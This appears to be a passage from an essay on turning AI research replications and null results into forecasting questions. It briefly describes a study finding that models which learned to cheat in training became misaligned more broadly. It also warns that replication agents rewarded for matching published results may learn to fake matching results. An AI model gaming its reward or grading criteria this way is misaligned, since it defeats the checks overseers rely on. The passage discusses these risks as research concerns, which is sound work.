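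The team expects most replications to find that everything works, with at most two very minor problems. If so, "Will it replicate?" would be a poor test question, because a model could do well by always answering yes. It would be better to ask whether an effect appears in another family of models or survives a stronger comparison. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* could supply such questions. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other ways, and this project repeated the experiments with open models and software to see whether the result holds more generally.

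A failed replication doesn't always settle the original claim, because the replicators may have made a mistake. The team plans to ask the original researchers for help and, if the cause remains unclear, to publish what it tried and say that the implications are unknown. In that case, it might remain unclear whether the effect is real, even though anyone could check whether the team had reproduced it by a certain date.

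One reader of the plan doubted that replications would save much effort, and another thought AI companies might already be checking important results privately. The plan's author replied that private checks would not help outsiders, and cited a Redwood Research paper as an example of work that needed scrutiny. The paper's authors later acknowledged that parts of their original account were misleading.

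Publishing null results would make the existing answers more representative. Suppose half of all experiments find an effect, and researchers publish all of those but only a fifth of the null results. Out of 100 experiments, readers see 50 that found an effect and ten that didn't, so the success rate looks like 83%. A model that learned to forecast 83% for a new experiment would have an expected Brier score of (0.83 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

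AI agents could produce many more answers. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 project proposed 1,601 alignment methods. If each agent had predicted its method's score before training a model, almost every method could have supplied a prediction with a known outcome. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to repeat published experiments and rewards them using automatically generated grading criteria. This could make replications much easier to run, but if the criteria reward an agent for matching the published result, it may learn to make its results match.

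Chen, Lee and colleagues found that their forecaster stopped improving after about 1,000 training questions, so a wider variety of questions might help more than a larger number. Agents could also run the experiments that settle slow disputes, but in the dispute over sparse autoencoders, most of the delay came from working out what to test. To shorten that delay, agents would need some of the judgement that developers hope to teach them with answerable questions.
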